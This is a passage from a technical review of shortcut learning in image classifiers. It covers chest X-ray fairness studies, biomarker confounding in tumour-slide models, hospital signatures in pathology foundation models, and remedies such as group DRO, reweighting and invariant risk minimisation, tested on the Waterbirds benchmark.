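Networks can also recognise some characteristics of the patient. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether chest X-ray models use age, sex and race as shortcuts, and whether correcting this at one hospital helps at others. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no abnormality. They tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

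For each model, the researchers compared how often it missed illness in different groups of patients. For the three diseases, this was the share of sick patients whom the model classified as healthy. The differences between the youngest and oldest adults reached 30 percentage points. To find out how much each model had learned about patients' age, sex and race, the researchers froze its internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict these attributes from them. This resembles the earlier source test, but the classifier uses the disease model's features instead of the raw image.

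Models whose features revealed more about patients' characteristics tended to have larger differences between patient groups in how often they missed illness. For the task of identifying normal X-rays, the correlation was 0.82 for age. This supports the idea that the models used these characteristics as shortcuts, but doesn't prove it, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a model may contain such information without using it.

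They compared ordinary training with several corrections. The simplest samples small groups more often to give them more weight, which narrowed the differences between groups in some cases. Another, GroupDRO, concentrates training on the group with the largest error. A third, DANN, trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the disease model's features, while the disease model is trained to make those predictions fail. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and DANN could close that gap with little loss of AUC.

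These results came from held-out patients at the training hospital, and even there the corrections had a drawback. In the models that detected normal X-rays, smaller differences between patient groups in missed illness tended to come with larger differences in calibration. A predicted risk of 20% might then correspond to different actual risks for old and young patients.

The benefit was unreliable at other hospitals. A model with a higher overall AUC in Boston usually had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over less consistently. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. In five of them, models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly linked to smaller gaps elsewhere. When the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs and the characteristic was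 age, however, the models ranked in almost the same order in Boston and elsewhere.

Moving a model to a new hospital can affect groups of patients differently. One model trained in California missed illness at nearly the same rate in men and women there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, a difference the developers could not have predicted from the Californian results.

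Yang and colleagues tested ways to choose a model when nobody has data from the hospital where it will be used. They kept only the models whose overall AUC was close to the best, then compared several ways of choosing among them using only data from the training hospital. Picking the model whose features revealed least about the patient led to smaller gaps between groups at the new sites, on average, than picking the model with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Of the training methods, DANN did best on this measure.

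This is a sensible default, but the evidence for it is limited to 42 combinations of site, diagnosis and characteristic. Only one of the outside collections recorded race, so the study doesn't show whether the advice about race holds beyond that site. The extremely small p-values seem to come from comparing 1,000 random resamplings of the same 42 results, which makes them a poor guide to what would happen at a new hospital.

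Removing all traces of a characteristic can also be wrong in principle. Yang and colleagues note that sex affects the risk of breast cancer directly, so a model that ignored it would lose real information. They recommend that hospitals test models on their own patients and keep monitoring the results for each group.

### Large pretrained models

Developers now often adapt a foundation model, a large network already trained on many images, to particular diagnoses. More varied training data might weaken some shortcuts. But *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on tools for detecting them, warns that a shortcut in the pretrained features can spread to every task that uses those features.

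*RoentMod* (2025) found that chest X-ray foundation models, and models that detect several diseases at once, changed their predictions for one disease because of signs of another. The mistake is understandable, since ill patients often have several conditions together, but it could mislead a doctor when only one is present. To test for it, the researchers built a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to an X-ray, and had radiologists check the altered images. A model's predictions for other diseases should have stayed much the same after the change.

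*RoentMod* reports that adding altered images to the training data removed this shortcut and could also improve the models. The method is attractive because developers can create images showing combinations of diseases that are rare in real records. However, the study dealt only with shortcuts from other diseases, so it doesn't show that the same approach would stop a model from recognising the hospital.

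*Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study of convolutional networks, the type Zech and colleagues used, covered different parts of medical images to see how the networks' scores changed. If a network can still make a diagnosis with the relevant area hidden, it must be using information from elsewhere in the image. The chest X-ray networks showed strong evidence of such shortcuts. The scores of the glaucoma networks, which used eye photographs, showed none, but the researchers caution that covering the rest of the image won't expose a shortcut inside the relevant area.

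*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review of the whole field, found that models with strong scores on internal data lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of people without the disease whom a model correctly clears) on external data. Most models still detected more than 85% of cases. A model that keeps detecting the disease but raises more false alarms may only need a new cut-off, so a drop in specificity isn't always the result of a shortcut.

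The review also found that training on data from several centres improved results at other centres. This agrees with the Indiana scores, where the network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images did best, even though recognising the hospital could improve its predictions during training.

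## Tumour-slide models and biomarkers that occur together

Neural networks can predict some genetic mutations in a tumour from an image of the tissue, which could replace an expensive laboratory test. But certain mutations often occur together, so a network can appear to predict one accurately by detecting signs of another. Unlike hospital markers on chest X-rays, this correlation comes from the disease itself, so testing the network at a new hospital may not reveal that it relies on the correlation.

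### From a stained slide to a molecular result

A biomarker is a measurable property of a tumour or patient that helps doctors predict the course of the disease or choose a treatment. For example, some breast tumours make too much of a protein called HER2, and drugs that target it greatly improve these patients' outlook. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* explains that biomarker tests, such as DNA sequencing, are slow and expensive, poorer laboratories may not run them at all, and a biopsy sometimes leaves too little tissue for them. Measuring tumour mutation burden, the number of mutations in a tumour's DNA, usually costs over $1,000, according to *Evaluating Cancer-Related Biomarkers Based on Pathological Images*.

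Pathologists already stain a thin slice of nearly every tumour with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, and examine it under a microscope. If a neural network could detect a biomarker from a scan of this slide, the hospital might not need a separate test for it. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, covers 110 studies that tried this in cancers of the digestive system and liver alone.

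The training labels come from patients who have had the molecular test. A label applies to the whole patient, so it doesn't show which part of the slide contains evidence of the mutation. Raju and Bameta (2026), in *State-Aware Interaction MIL for Rare Joint Molecular Phenotype Prediction in Colorectal Cancer*, use a common solution. They cut each slide into small square tiles, and a network already trained on many slides turns tile i into a list of numbers, hᵢ. A smaller network gives each tile a weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and the slide's summary is the weighted average

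z = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_N h_N

A final step converts z into a probability that the mutation is present. Training adjusts the smaller network and the final step until these probabilities fit the labels. Any visible feature that is more common in patients with the mutation will improve the fit, whether or not the mutation causes it.

### How one marker can stand in for another

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have marker A and 240 have marker B. A model detects B perfectly but can't detect A, and it predicts A whenever it finds B. (These numbers are invented.)

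| Patients | With A | Without A | With A, flagged | Without A, flagged | AUC for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 80% | 10% | 0.85 |
| B present | 160 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| B absent | 40 | 720 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

The model seems to predict A well across all 1,000 patients. However, it gives the same score to everyone who has B, and likewise to everyone who doesn't, so within either group its scores don't separate patients with A from those without. Stratification, which means splitting the test patients by a suspected confounder, exposes the shortcut without looking inside the model, but it requires a record of B for each patient.

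In colorectal cancer, for example, mutations in the gene BRAF tend to occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. MSI often arises when a tumour has switched off a DNA-repair gene called MLH1. BRAF mutations are common in those tumours but uncommon when the MSI comes from Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition.

Raju and Bameta give the counts for 443 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive of tumour slides and genetic data. Of these, 375 had neither MSI nor a BRAF mutation, 27 had only MSI, 11 had only a BRAF mutation and 30 had both. The odds of a BRAF mutation were about 38 times as high in patients with MSI as in those without. A model that had learned only to detect MSI, and did so perfectly, would flag 30 of the 41 patients with a BRAF mutation and clear 375 of the 402 without one, giving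 it an AUC of 0.83 for predicting BRAF mutations.

Nobody made a mistake in collecting these data, and the correlation would probably hold at most hospitals. It could help a researcher roughly estimate how many patients have BRAF mutations, but it would not be enough for a doctor choosing a treatment. MSI makes a tumour more likely to respond to immunotherapy, while tumours with the most common BRAF mutation need a different combination of drugs. The MSI detector would wrongly report a BRAF mutation in the 27 patients with only MSI and miss it in the 11 with only BRAF.

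### What happened within subgroups

Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, looked for this problem in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They first measured which biomarkers occurred together, or avoided each other, more often than chance would explain. They then trained models to predict individual biomarkers and tested them within groups of patients who had the same status for a related marker, the same tumour grade or a similar mutation burden. (Grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks.)

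The AUC for MSI fell substantially when the researchers split patients by BRAF status, and the AUC for BRAF fell similarly when they split them by MSI status. Models for the oestrogen receptor, which guides hormone treatment in breast cancer, also did much worse among patients with a CDH1 mutation.

One reviewer asked whether these results were limited to the two types of model in the original manuscript. The replies, in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, describe new experiments with TITAN, a foundation model pretrained on 330,000 slides. The researchers used TITAN's features to train one model to predict a single biomarker and another to predict several together. They trained both models on TCGA and validated them externally on CPTAC, a second public collection. The table shows the models' AUCs for mutations in the gene TP53 in endometrial cancer.

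| Model | TCGA, all | TCGA, high grade | CPTAC, all | CPTAC, high grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Several together | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Another reviewer had suggested building the links between biomarkers into the model. Predicting several biomarkers together seems to help, since the model that did so lost less accuracy on CPTAC, but it still did poorly on the high-grade tumours there.

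The AUC of one of the original models fell further, from 0.70 on high-grade tumours in TCGA to 0.36 on those in CPTAC. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to TP53 mutations being more frequent in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less frequent in high-grade tumours in CPTAC. That can't be the whole explanation, because AUC doesn't depend on how common the mutation is and every tumour in this comparison is high-grade. The model may have relied on a feature that varies among high-grade tumours and is linked to TP53 differently in the two collections. Chance could also have contributed if the group had few patients.

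AUC can be lower within one grade even when a model isn't using a shortcut. If a mutation makes tumours more abnormal, a high grade is partly a visible effect of the mutation, and comparing only high-grade tumours removes a legitimate clue. This objection is weaker for MSI and BRAF, because a doctor needs to know which of the two a patient has.

The second reviewer also suspected that differences between patient populations, rather than tumour biology, explained the results. In response, the researchers repeated their breast cancer analysis on 717 patients, all of them White. The AUC for the oestrogen receptor was 0.85 overall but 0.66 for grade 1 tumours, so differences in race are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. But they appear to have trained a separate model for each grade in this analysis, so some of the drop could come from training on fewer patients.

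### Comparing a network with tumour grade

Pathologists already record the grade, so a useful network should give doctors information beyond the grade. The University of Warwick's press release *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* reports that on certain tasks the networks scored just over 80%, compared with around 75% for predictions from grade alone. These figures are probably AUCs, the study's main measure, although the press release calls them accuracy.

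On those tasks, grade alone predicted nearly as well as the network. An AUC of 0.80 is 0.30 above the 0.50 expected from guessing, but only 0.05 above the 0.75 from grade alone. This doesn't prove that the network relied on grade, because two predictors can reach similar scores from different evidence. If the network did use different evidence, combining its score with grade would predict better than either one alone. A developer can check this by adding the network's score to a model that already includes grade, or by testing the network among tumours of the same grade.

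The baseline is also easy to calculate and would have been useful in several of the earlier cases. Zech and colleagues did something similar when they scored a rule based only on which hospital an X-ray came from.

### Hospital signatures in the tumour archive

Models can also identify where a slide was made, as they can with X-rays. Laboratories preserve tissue differently, stain it for different lengths of time and use different scanners. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which institution had sent a slide to TCGA. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancers. Standard methods of evening out the colours reduced the AUC only modestly.

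Hospitals also treat different patients, so a model could use the signature to predict patient characteristics that vary between hospitals. To measure the effect, Howard and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the archive for cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. Ordinary cross-validation put slides from the same hospital in both training and test sets. Preserved-site cross-validation kept all of a hospital's slides in one part, while matching the proportions of positive and negative cases across the parts as closely as possible.

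Of 56 characteristics that the networks could predict under the ordinary method, 51 had a lower AUC under the stricter one, and 20 were no longer detectable. For genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507. For mutations in the gene RNF43 in colorectal cancer, it fell from 0.688 to 0.494. Howard and colleagues caution that some of the mutations were rare, so chance may account for some of the declines.

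Predictions of BRAF and MSI passed this test with little loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that the networks were detecting something in the tumours rather than the hospital's stain. But the test could not show whether the networks could tell the two markers apart, because the markers occur together at every hospital that has enough of these patients. A network can therefore pass a check for one kind of shortcut while still relying on the other.

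The pathology foundation models released since then still contain hospital signatures. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) found the 50 images whose model features were most similar to each image's. They divided the number of these with the same cancer type by the number from the same hospital. Only one of ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. A larger study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), found weaknesses in all 20 models it tested. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified clearly malignant tissue as healthy because the tissue came from a hospital that had supplied almost only healthy samples.

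An average score can hide how many images are affected. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) checked whether each image in a collection of tumour and normal tissue lay closer to images with the same diagnosis from other hospitals or to images with a different diagnosis from its own hospital. The images from its own hospital were closer for 9% of images in the best of 20 models and 99% in the worst.

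There has been progress on reducing these signatures. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used a dataset in which the same pieces of tissue, or adjacent slices, had been through 13 staining procedures and seven scanners. The researchers trained seven foundation models to give matching locations similar features, whatever the stain or scanner. The models' scores on a newer robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1, went from a range of 0.47 to 0.86 before this training to a range of 0.84 to 0.91 after it. The researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training, so the later scores may be somewhat inflated. But the models also improved on average at classifying tumours in CPTAC, which the researchers did not use to make that decision.

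Training a model to ignore differences between two images of the same tissue would not teach it to distinguish BRAF from MSI, because a tumour with both markers has both whichever stain is used.

### Separating the markers, and using the models for triage

More data could help if it included enough patients with only one of the two markers. Of the 443 colorectal patients, 11 had a BRAF mutation and no MSI, so a test set made up of a fifth of the patients would include about two of them. Dawood and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect enough examples of every combination, given how many biomarkers there are.

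Raju and Bameta tried to make better use of the existing patients with a model that has a separate branch for each marker and learns to distinguish all four combinations, instead of treating everyone without both markers as a single negative group. The AUC was 0.94 for telling patients with both markers from those with neither, but only 0.64 for telling patients with both from those with MSI alone and 0.68 from those with BRAF alone. Even a model designed to separate the markers was therefore much worse at identifying which of them a patient had than at detecting that the tumour differed from those with neither.

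Dawood and colleagues conclude that current models should not replace molecular tests. One reviewer had asked why an oncologist would accept a prediction that is 90% accurate when a standard test is available. The researchers replied that the models could still help to choose which patients to test first, to study old samples with too little tissue left, to screen patients in drug research and to suggest hypotheses. Another reviewer wanted to know how accurate a model would have to be. They declined to name a single AUC, because the answer depends on how common the biomarker is and what a mistake would cost. (Only one of the three reviewers reported on the revised paper, and was satisfied with it.)

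Using a model for triage also requires care. If a hospital used the invented model above to decide whom to test for marker A, it would run 240 tests instead of 1,000 and find 160 of the 200 patients with A. The 40 it missed would be the patients with A but not B. The researchers therefore want a triage model to perform consistently across subgroups and a molecular test to confirm its results. Confirming only the positive results would correct the 80 false alarms in this example, but it would not find the 40 missed patients.

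## The Waterbirds experiment and why training favours the background

Waterbirds is a collection of composite photographs for testing whether image networks recognise birds or their surroundings. Its makers chose the misleading cue and recorded it for every image, so researchers can measure its effect directly and compare ways of reducing it. With X-rays and tumour slides, by contrast, researchers had to work out afterwards which cues a network could have used.

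### Four groups of birds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted each one onto a new background of either water (the ocean or a lake) or land (forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The network's task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

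In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because the same split would have left too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy reliably.

The researchers used ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ordinary photographs. After training, it classified every training image correctly. It averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) gives results for each group from a similar network.

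| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 77.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 57.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 93.6% |

These accuracies average 97.0% when the groups are weighted by their share of the training set. The same network scores 85.8% on the test set, where the backgrounds are evenly split.

A rule that used only the background would score 95% on the training mix and 0% on the two smaller groups. The network scored well above 0% on both groups, so it also used the bird. Its accuracy was lowest for waterbirds on land, perhaps because the background suggested a landbird and about 77% of the training images show landbirds.

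### Geometric skew

In the example of cows and camels, the background predicted the label better than the animal's shape did. This can't fully explain the Waterbirds result, because a bird's species always determines its label. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why models still learn to use the background when another feature is enough to decide every case.

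They began with a model with only two inputs. Let y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The shape reading s always equals y, while the background b equals y in 95% of photographs and −y in the other 5%. A linear classifier computes us + vb and predicts "cow" if the result is positive. The margin, y(us + vb), is positive when the prediction is correct, and larger when the example lies further on the correct side of the decision boundary.

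The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights (the lowest u² + v²) that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, approaches this classifier if it runs long enough on data that a linear rule can separate. The conditions are u + v ≥ 1 for the usual backgrounds and u − v ≥ 1 for the unusual ones, so the smallest weights are u = 1 and v = 0. This classifier does not use the background at all, however strong the correlation, as long as there are some exceptions. Real networks do use the background, so the simple model fails to reproduce their behaviour.

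Real animals, however, vary in how clearly they show their shape. Suppose that the shape reading is y multiplied by a clarity between 0 and 1. A large group of photographs will probably include some very unclear animals, but a small group may not. Let the least clear animal on a usual background have a clarity of 0.25, and let every animal on an unusual background have a clarity of 1. The conditions become

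0.25u + v ≥ 1 and u − v ≥ 1

Without the background (v = 0), u would have to be 4. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are u = 1.6 and v = 0.6, so the max-margin classifier now uses the background. It labels every training photograph correctly, but it will mislabel any new animal on an unusual background with a clarity below 0.375, because 1.6 times the clarity is then less than 0.6. A classifier that used only shape would label all these animals correctly.

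Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the small group by shape alone, divided by the size needed for the whole dataset. They prove that, in a class of simple tasks,

1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example r is 1/4, so the bounds are 0 and 3, which barely constrain v. But as the small group shrinks, r approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1, so the classifier has to rely on the background. If the small group is as demanding as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the upper bound forces v to 0.

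The argument depends on larger datasets needing larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues found this pattern in two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. They suspect this happens because larger samples include more hard examples, but they don't prove it.

### Statistical skew

The number of examples in each group can also matter, even if every animal is perfectly clear. In that case the max-margin classifier ignores the background, but gradient descent takes an extremely long time to reach that classifier.

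Suppose training starts with both weights at zero and uses the loss exp(−margin). Every example then has the same loss and the same influence on the first step. The 95% of photographs with usual backgrounds push v up and the other 5% push it down, so v at first grows 0.9 times as fast as u. The growth of v stops when the two influences balance:

0.95 × exp(−v) = 0.05 × exp(v), which gives v = ½ ln 19 ≈ 1.47

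The shape weight u keeps growing, which gradually makes the background less important. But as u grows, the losses shrink and the training steps get smaller, so u grows only with the logarithm of training time. Reducing v from a fifth of u to a tenth of u takes about 1,600 times as much training. Nobody trains for that long, so the classifier keeps some of the reliance on the background that it picked up in its first steps.

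To separate this effect from geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then repeated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an image adds no new conditions for a max-margin classifier to satisfy, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained with the repeated copies still relied more on the cue than networks trained on the original balanced set, for both handwritten digits and colour photographs.

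The proofs cover linear classifiers on simple tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other causes to appear in deep networks and more realistic data, and they leave open whether one remedy could address them all.

### Some features are learned sooner

Networks learn some features much faster than others. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied this with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes a network's output on other examples. The kernel splits the output into separate features, each with a number λ that sets its learning speed. In the simplest case,

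error left in a feature = starting error × exp(−ηλt)

where η is the step size and t is the training time. If the background has a λ of 10 and the bird has a λ of 1, then by the time the network has removed 95% of the error in the background feature, 74% of the error in the bird feature remains. (The two values of λ are invented.)

Lim and colleagues prove that, in linear networks, features shared by a larger cluster of examples have a larger λ. In Waterbirds, most images belong to clusters in which the background matches the bird. When the researchers trained a small non-linear network on Waterbirds, the features with the largest λ focused mainly on the background.

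The results of Sagawa and colleagues also suggest that networks learn to use the background first. After one pass through the training images, their ordinary network had an average test accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. Classifying by background alone would give 95% and 0%. After 300 passes, worst-group accuracy had risen to 60.0%. The network may also have been biased early on towards the more common label, "landbird", so the background may not fully explain the first result.

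Learning speed alone would not matter if the slower features eventually caught up. Lim and colleagues show that they may not. In their linear model, when the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the final weight on a cluster's feature is

πm / (σ² + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and σ² is the average variance within the clusters. Suppose there are two clusters, with 95% and 5% of the images, and m is 1 for both. If σ² is 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05. If σ² is 0.001, they are 0.999 and 0.98. The larger cluster's feature therefore dominates only if images within a cluster vary a good deal, as real photographs do. This preference can persist even when developers adjust training to control the margins, so the max-margin effect can't be the only cause.

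### Reweighting the groups

The simplest remedy is to show the network each group equally often. At each training step, the developer picks a group at random and then an image from that group. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land then appears about 62 times as often as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the label.

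Reweighting fixes each group's importance in advance, but some groups are harder to learn than others of the same size. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training instead. It tries to minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

largest group loss = max over groups g of (1/n_g) × [sum of ℓ(f(x), y) over the n_g examples in group g]

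Sagawa and colleagues minimise this with a network whose adjustable numbers are θ and a weight q_g for each group. The weights start equal and always add up to 1. Each update has three steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, pick an example from it, and calculate the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q × ℓ), then divide all the group weights by their total.
3. Replace θ with θ − η_θ × q_g × (gradient of ℓ).

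Here η_q and η_θ are step sizes, and the gradient is the direction in which ℓ increases fastest. With four groups, each weight starts at 0.25. If η_q is 0.1 and the example has a loss of 2, its group's weight rises to about 0.29 and the others fall to about 0.24. A group with large losses gains weight over many updates, so its examples change the network more.

The table compares the methods on Waterbirds and on CelebA, the celebrity photographs mentioned earlier. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group was blond men.

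| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Reweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Both methods lowered average accuracy by a few points. Reweighting was less dependable than group DRO. On a third dataset, made up of sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with reweighting, below the 66.4% from ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

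Group DRO works poorly if the network can memorise the training set, because once the loss is close to zero in every group, the method has little left to correct. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% for both group DRO and ordinary training. The remedy was to stop training early or add a strong penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit every image. With the penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% on the worst group in Waterbirds. The same penalty lowered ordinary training's worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every image keeps its average accuracy high by fitting the larger groups instead of the smallest.

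Small groups are also easier to memorise. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

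Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, though the labels don't have to be perfect. In one test on CelebA, the researchers replaced the gender label with a lipstick label and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO then reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

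The method also assumes that the training images in a small group are typical of that group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that 56 images may be a poor sample of waterbirds on land. When they changed which kinds of minority images appeared in training and testing, existing methods did badly. Their own method also accounts for changes within each group, and allows for larger changes in smaller groups.

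### Retraining only the last layer

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes deep feature reweighting, a remedy that takes fewer resources and was published by Kirichenko and colleagues in 2023. The method assumes that an ordinary network has learned to recognise the bird as well as the background, but that its last layer gives the background too much weight. The developer trains a network in the usual way, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.

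Kirichenko and colleagues got results similar to those of group DRO with a balanced dataset a quarter of the size of the original training set. The method worked better when the balanced images had not been part of the original training. These results are evidence that the earlier layers often contain the information the network needs. But the balanced dataset can be only four times the size of the smallest of the four groups, so with 56 waterbirds on land, a developer could use at most 224 images. And if the earlier layers never learned to recognise the bird, retraining the last layer can't help.

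### Predictors that stay optimal across environments

Invariant risk minimisation, from the 2019 paper by Arjovsky and colleagues that popularised the cow example, needs training data from several environments, such as different regions or hospitals. It looks for features Φ and a final classifier w that meet this condition:

in every environment, w makes the smallest error of any classifier that uses Φ

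Suppose cows and camels are equally common. In one region, 95% of cows are on grass and 95% of camels are on sand, while in another both figures are 80%. An animal on grass then has a 95% chance of being a cow in the first region and an 80% chance in the second. No single classifier based on the background is optimal in both regions, so the method should reject the background. If an animal with a cow-like shape has a 90% chance of being a cow in both regions, the same classifier based on shape is optimal in both, and the method can keep the shape.

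Each photograph needs only a record of its region, and nobody has to identify the background as the problem. But the background must predict the label differently in different regions. If it matched the label 95% of the time in both, it would pass the test. The original Waterbirds training set has this problem because it is a single collection in which 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background.

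### DomainBed and careful ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had proposed many methods for making models work on data from new sources, but had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed, with seven image collections, each divided into several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained networks on all but one of a collection's domains, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for each domain. They compared nine algorithms, including group DRO, invariant risk minimisation and ordinary training, and trained 45,900 networks.

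Careful ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods. On four of the collections, it also beat the best published results, by between 0.8 and 2.0 percentage points. The comparison with published results is weaker, because most earlier work on two of the four collections used a smaller network than the ResNet-50 in DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also randomly varied the crops and colours of most training images, which can imitate some of the differences between domains. A better network and more varied images might therefore produce part of the improvement that earlier papers credited to special algorithms.

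The result is compatible with the gains on Waterbirds. In six of the seven collections, the domain changes how the images look but probably gives little information about the correct label. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label in training but not in the test. DomainBed's version of group DRO also gave more weight to whole domains with large errors, whereas Sagawa and colleagues defined groups by both bird and background.

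Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. A developer could choose them using held-out images from the training domains, or by leaving out each training domain in turn, training a network on the others, and testing it on the one left out. Using images from the test domain is easier, but a developer usually doesn't have any.

Later comparisons have been mixed. Delzer and Bender cite several in which ordinary training sometimes equalled or beat newer methods. In their own study, methods that start by analysing how a network makes its decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters an image just enough to change the network's answer. If the correct answer is still the same, according to a human expert or an unbiased model,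 the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. For example, the method might turn the forest behind a landbird into a lake, which would provide the missing kind of image. Bender helped to develop this method, so an independent test would be valuable. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO only after the networks had learned the shortcut, not from the start of training, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

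### Finding the small groups without labels

Most of these remedies work only if someone has recorded the misleading cue. Some earlier methods avoid this by giving more weight to images that a partly trained network gets wrong. But the developer usually still needs images with group labels to decide when to stop the first round of training.

Kumar looks for the small groups after training has finished. By then the network classifies almost every training image correctly, but it may have memorised the exceptions. Kumar blurs each training image, which removes fine detail but leaves the broad colours and shapes, and checks whether the network's prediction changes. Kumar then splits the images of each kind of bird by whether the prediction changed, and trains a new network with equal weight on the four resulting groups.

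The answer changed for about 70% of the images in the two small groups, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The table compares the new network with one trained in the ordinary way and one trained with reweighting by the true groups.

| Test group | Ordinary training | Groups found by blurring | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
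| Landbirds on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, more than four-fifths of the gain from using the true group labels. Accuracy improved much less for landbirds on water, probably because the blur test also selected many ordinary images. Only about a third of the landbirds it selected were on water, while about half of the waterbirds were on land. By a rough calculation, the new weighting raised the share of unusual backgrounds from 5% to about 18% for landbirds and 26% for waterbirds. With the true group labels, both shares would be 50%.

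Kumar reports one run on one dataset and says other amounts of blur remain untested. Blurring also suits this cue, because a lake still looks like water when it is out of focus. If the shortcut were a small date stamp or the metal token on an X-ray, blurring could erase it, and the answers might change for the ordinary images instead of the exceptions.

### Choosing a corrected model from very few examples

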